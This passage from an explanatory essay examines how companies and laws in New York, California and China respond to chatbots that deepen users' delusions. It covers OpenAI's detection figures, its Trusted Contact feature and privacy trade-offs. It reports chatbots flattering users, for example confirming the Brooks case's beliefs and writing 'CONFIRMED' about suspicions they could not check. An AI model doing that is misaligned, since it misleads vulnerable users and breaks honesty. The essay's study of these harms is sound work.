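| Flags in several conversations | It asks what would disprove the belief, and suggests a break or an outside test | Some annoyance |
| The user rejects a test they had agreed to, or plans a costly step | It suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional | Embarrassment, and perhaps lost trust |
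| Danger to life | A person reviews the chat and may alert an emergency contact | A serious loss of privacy |

The first step would probably benefit most users even after a false alarm, because an honest objection is also useful to someone whose idea is sound. It would also provide the contrary evidence that the detector needs. Nobody has tested this sequence. A user who dislikes the change could also move to a more agreeable chatbot.

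Morrin and colleagues warn against abruptly ending a conversation, which they compare to a therapist walking out when the session becomes difficult. In psychotherapy, patients whose treatment ends prematurely tend to do worse. This is a reason to test refusals before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal harms users, since patients who are doing badly may also be more likely to leave.

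### What companies do now

In 2025 OpenAI had little idea how many of its users were in trouble. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that appears in Khaleej Times, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. According to MIT Media Lab's excerpt from the same article, safety researchers had suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some staff thought the study behind the idea was too small, and the company did not act on it for months.

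Brooks's case shows that someone also has to act on what is detected. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks wrote to the company, its support team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memories. When he objected, the team sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and 0.15% show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI called the figures rough and said the groups overlap, and it does not appear to have updated them. They can't be compared directly with the 0.048% for Claude,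 which is a share of conversations rather than users, and they don't measure how many users would reject evidence against a belief.

Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may alert if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when software detects a possible serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message without any chat text.

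This design limits the harm from false alarms, but a delusion alone doesn't trigger an alert. A man who believed that he had broken encryption would have to write about harming himself before anyone contacted his brother. He would also have to have chosen his brother in advance. He could remove him at any time, and someone who has come to distrust his family may well do so. OpenAI gave no figures on whether the alerts help.

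The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in the same month also carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, a weakness the summaries address. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 39% gain could be, for example, from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%. The tests measured what ChatGPT wrote rather than what happened to users, and the summaries don't cover delusions.

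ChatGPT now sometimes suggests breaks, and it refers people in distress to helplines, professionals or people they trust. OpenAI has not published evidence that these messages change false beliefs or reduce dependence.

### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to software.

| Law | In force | What providers must respond to | Regular reminders |
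|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S. 3008 | November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts | At the start and every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Every three hours for users known to be minors |
| China, Interim Measures | July 2026 | Extreme distress, self-harm, major financial loss, and signs of dependence | Every two hours of continuous use |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, doesn't require companies to look for emotional dependence or delusions. As enacted, it lets people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its July 2027 start date applies only to annual reports on matters such as how often a company referred users to crisis services. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*, which also describes the New York law, gives that date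 as the start of the California law itself.

China's rules on AI companions come closest to a duty to detect dependence. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions or cater to them excessively in ways that create dependence and damage their real relationships. Providers must also collect an emergency contact and alert that person if a user's life is in danger or the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. Fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health.

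The response to dependence itself is mild. The December 2025 draft would have made providers intervene when users showed signs of addiction, GDN Online reported. The final Article 18, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires them to show a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. A mild response is sensible because many alarms would be false, but this reminder addresses the belief that the content comes from a person, which few users in a spiral hold. Brooks, for example, knew he was talking to an AI.

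The Chinese rules also exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. An advisory AI could therefore fall outside the rules even if a user trusted it completely.

### Privacy and unusual beliefs

Detecting entrenchment means monitoring some of the most private things people write. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues suggested detection filters and acknowledged that privacy concerns could prevent their use. The grouped summaries Anthropic uses avoid much of the privacy problem, but they can only show how common a pattern is, and helping a particular person requires identifying that person.

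Companies can reduce the intrusion by letting the chatbot respond without informing staff, deleting warning notes quickly and asking users in advance whom to contact. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that companies should explain when and why a safeguard is active. This is especially important for people who already fear surveillance, because secret monitoring would make their fear partly true. But an opt-in system will miss people who see no reason to join, who may include those most at risk.

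Protecting vulnerable users better can also require more intrusive data. Legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), who are Chinese, criticize China's new rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and want mental condition to count as well. A provider would then have to know or guess which of its users were mentally ill.

Another objection is that companies should not judge what their users believe. An AI model can't determine from a transcript whether a woman's former partner is stalking her. The distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues describe include claims about property fraud, police surveillance, and "AI consciousness and corporate abuse". Some such claims are true, and an AI company has an interest in how its software classifies complaints about AI companies. Governments have interests too, and the Chinese rules that protect users from manipulation also ban content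 that violates "socialist core values" or promotes illegal religious activities.

It is best to judge the chatbot's conduct before the user's beliefs. A company can detect that its chatbot has written "CONFIRMED" about a user's suspicion that it could not check, and correct that without deciding whether the suspicion is true. Outside auditors could test the company's detector on true but surprising claims to see how often it raises an alarm. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good evidence.

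Morrin and colleagues point out that people whose thoughts seem far removed from reality may pose no risk to anyone, while some of the highest-risk patients say the least. Many people would also fail a belief-flexibility test on their religious or political convictions. Inflexibility alone is a poor reason to intervene. A retired man may be certain that his chatbot has a soul, whatever anyone tells him, and still sleep well, see his friends and pay his bills. His family would have a reason to step in if he stopped sleeping or put his house up for sale to buy the chatbot a computer.
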